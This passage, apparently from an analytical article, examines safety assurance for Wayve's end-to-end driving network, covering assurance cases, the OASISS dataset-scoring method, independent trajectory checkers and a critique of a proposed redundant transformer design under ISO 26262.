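Wayve took part through Eric Barbier, a functional-safety engineer who joined the company in 2019 and co-wrote the paper. Wayve also leads DriveSafeAI, a £1.9 million research project with Warwick. Innovate UK Business Connect's *DriveSafeAI* presents the project as a response to the need for independent safety validation. A project led by the developer can produce useful methods, but someone outside it would have to validate Wayve's cars.

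The paper gives little information about AV2.0. It describes the system as a single network trained to perform all driving tasks, and the two articles it cites for this are about AI in communication networks. Chen and colleagues publish three of the 15 worksheets in the full case, covering about a fifth of the subcases. The published worksheets list types of evidence but not the evidence itself. All 17 entries on testing staff are CVs, and all 15 on methods after deployment are descriptions of techniques, each to be confirmed by an audit.

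The worksheets have no column for defeaters, which would probably have been the most informative part. Driving results would belong under "materials" in the worksheet for the verification and validation phase, which is not among the three. The paper therefore shows how Wayve could organise a safety case but provides no collision rate or test result to support one.

The nearest thing to a measurement is OASISS, a method Warwick and Wayve developed together for scoring datasets. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes its three steps. The first checks that the training and test data cover the conditions the car is likely to meet, such as occasional snow in London, even if the car isn't designed to drive in it. The second checks that situations appear in realistic proportions. The third lets developers justify any shortfall.

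Realistic proportions help in estimating an overall accident rate but can make rare events harder to learn. If fast motorcycles are rare on the road, a representative dataset will contain few of them. Wang and colleagues had to train their planner more often on rare patterns for this reason. OASISS also scores the data, not the driving, so a network could learn the wrong behavior from a dataset with an excellent score.

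Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of their criteria are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence, and they plan to look for ways to quantify confidence. That would be valuable because many well-supported claims can together leave a lot of doubt. If an assessor were 99% sure of each of 150 subcases, and the doubts were independent, the chance that all 150 held would be 22%. This isn't the probability that the car is safe, because some failures, such as an outdated CV, would not cause a crash. A developer also has to know which claims matter most.

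### What a process argument can and cannot cover

A broad assurance case can deal with hazards that a collision checker misses. The side claim about complete requirements should lead a team to check whether its requirements cover red lights, stopping in a live lane and needless braking. After deployment, engineers could notice that cars across the fleet are overtaking with too little room, and correct this before anyone crashes. Chen and colleagues also include a new hazard analysis and further testing when the system changes, which matters for a network that developers retrain often.

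All of this work happens before or after a drive, so the assurance case can't stop the network from steering across the centre line in front of an oncoming car. The network would still have to satisfy the ASIL D goal alone, and neither the assurance case nor ISO/PAS 8800 provides a method for verifying that it does.

A developer who uses a checker still needs an assurance case. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*, type approval for automated vehicles will involve a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. Tests of how many dangerous trajectories a checker stops could be part of that evidence. The assurance case could also show that a particular car needs a checker.

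### Does Wayve use a separate safety layer?

Qualcomm (2026) sells its own Active Safety software with the Wayve AI Driver, on a platform with redundancy, real-time monitoring and isolation between systems. This could support a D(D) + QM(D) split if the safety software can override the network and doesn't depend on it, but Qualcomm doesn't explain how the two interact. Active safety software often provides functions such as automatic emergency braking, which would not necessarily stop a car from drifting into an empty oncoming lane.

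Nissan combines the AI Driver with its own Ground Truth Perception, which includes lidar. The prototypes have 11 cameras, five radars and one lidar, according to Nissan's *Next-generation ProPILOT*. Nissan doesn't specify whether the lidar provides independent data for a checker or only more data for the system that drives.

Wayve's job adverts suggest that it uses conventional safety engineering. The advert for a *Safety System Engineer* includes decisions on decompositions among the duties, and another mentions hazard analyses and the integration of safety-critical systems from other companies. Kendall's criticism of hybrids therefore doesn't mean that Wayve's products rely on one unchecked network. But none of these descriptions establishes that an independent component can reject the network's trajectory. By contrast, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes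 a separate onboard layer that validates the trajectories from its learned model.

For now, people provide much of the protection in Wayve's cars. Nissan's system is level 2, so the driver remains responsible. Popa (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that Mercedes-Benz will also use the software for driving assistance, not autonomy. Wayve's rides with Uber, launched in London on 3 September, are supervised (Wayve, 2026), with a person at the wheel (CBS News, *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*, 2026).

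### Redundancy inside a transformer

In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) try to build redundancy into the network itself. They work at the Technical University of Munich, where Pek developed his external checker. A transformer is a type of neural network that splits its input into small pieces, called tokens, and calculates how much weight to give each one, a process called attention.

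In the proposed design, each kind of sensor data has its own encoder, a part of the network that converts the data into a list of numbers. If xᵢ is the data from sensor i, its encoder Eᵢ produces

zᵢ = Eᵢ(xᵢ)

All the encoders output their results in the same format, or "shared latent space". Attention then combines these results into one description of the scene. Separate decoders turn this description into outputs such as driving commands or the outlines of nearby vehicles.

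Kirchner and colleagues expect the sensors to complement one another when they all work. If one fails, they expect the others to keep supplying information so that the car can continue driving with reduced performance. This works only if the remaining sensors provide enough information for the task. A lidar can measure the distance to an oncoming car without a camera, but it can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

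They compare separate encoders to the independent subsystems of ISO 26262, and attention to the voting and monitoring in conventional designs. The proposal is a concept without experiments, so one can only infer from the design which failures it might tolerate:

| Failure | Could the network cope? |
|---|---|
| Low sun blinds the camera | Possibly, if lidar is enough and training included such cases |
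| The lidar stops sending data | Possibly, under similar conditions |
| The lidar sends plausible but wrong distances | Uncertain, because the network has to recognise which sensor is wrong |
| Training labels contain the same error for every sensor | Probably not |
| The fusion stage or the decoder fails | No |
| The only computer running the network fails | No |

### Separate encoders, shared everything else

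The comparison with voting is too generous. In a two-out-of-three vote, one faulty channel cannot outvote two good ones, but attention has no such limit. It usually gives each token a score sᵢ and a weight of

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Two tokens with equal scores each get half the attention weight. If a fault raises one score by 5, that token gets 99.3%. Training may teach the network to give damaged data a low score, but someone would have to show that it does so for faults it has never encountered. If it doesn't, a fault in one branch can suppress correct information from another, which would be a cascading failure under ISO 26262.

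The encoders also fail the first condition for a split. A camera encoder outputs a list of numbers, not a trajectory, so it can't keep the car out of oncoming traffic by itself. Both it and the lidar encoder need the same fusion stage and decoder. Those shared parts would keep the full ASIL D rating, so the split wouldn't solve the team's original problem. A real split would need camera and lidar branches that each have their own decoder and can meet the goal alone, plus a verified component to choose between their outputs.

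Training usually links the branches as well. If engineers train the whole network together, errors in the final output adjust all the encoders at once, which risks the problem Mobileye raised about sensor fusion. Training the encoders separately would help, but shared labels could still link their mistakes.

The implementation that Kirchner and colleagues describe is less independent than their concept, which had separate encoders for camera and lidar. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills in the gaps between them and aligns the result with the image. A single Vision Transformer, a transformer for images, then processes the combined data. The other encoder handles text, such as a driver's request for a new destination, so it does not help detect an oncoming lorry.

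Putting lidar data into image form lets engineers reuse existing vision-language models without changing their architecture. Kirchner and colleagues also expect it to keep the car's understanding of the scene consistent if the camera fails. But the projection relies on knowing exactly how the lidar and camera are mounted. If one rotates by one degree, a lidar point 100 m away lands about 1.7 m to the side, nearly the width of a car. The network could then assign an oncoming car's distance to the road beside it, even though both sensors work.

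Kirchner and colleagues list depth maps estimated from a single camera among their suggested inputs, alongside camera images and lidar. Such a map may help the network judge distance, but it adds little redundancy, because low sun spoils both the image and the map if they come from the same camera.

Kirchner and colleagues leave the main questions to future work: how to verify that the internal representations are independent, how to monitor the fusion, and how to test the design under real failures. A first experiment could replay recorded drives with each sensor in turn switched off, then sending false but plausible data, and count the dangerous trajectories. Good results would support using the network as a QM(D) planner under a separate checker, since a planner that produces few dangerous trajectories when a camera fails leaves fewer for the checker to catch.
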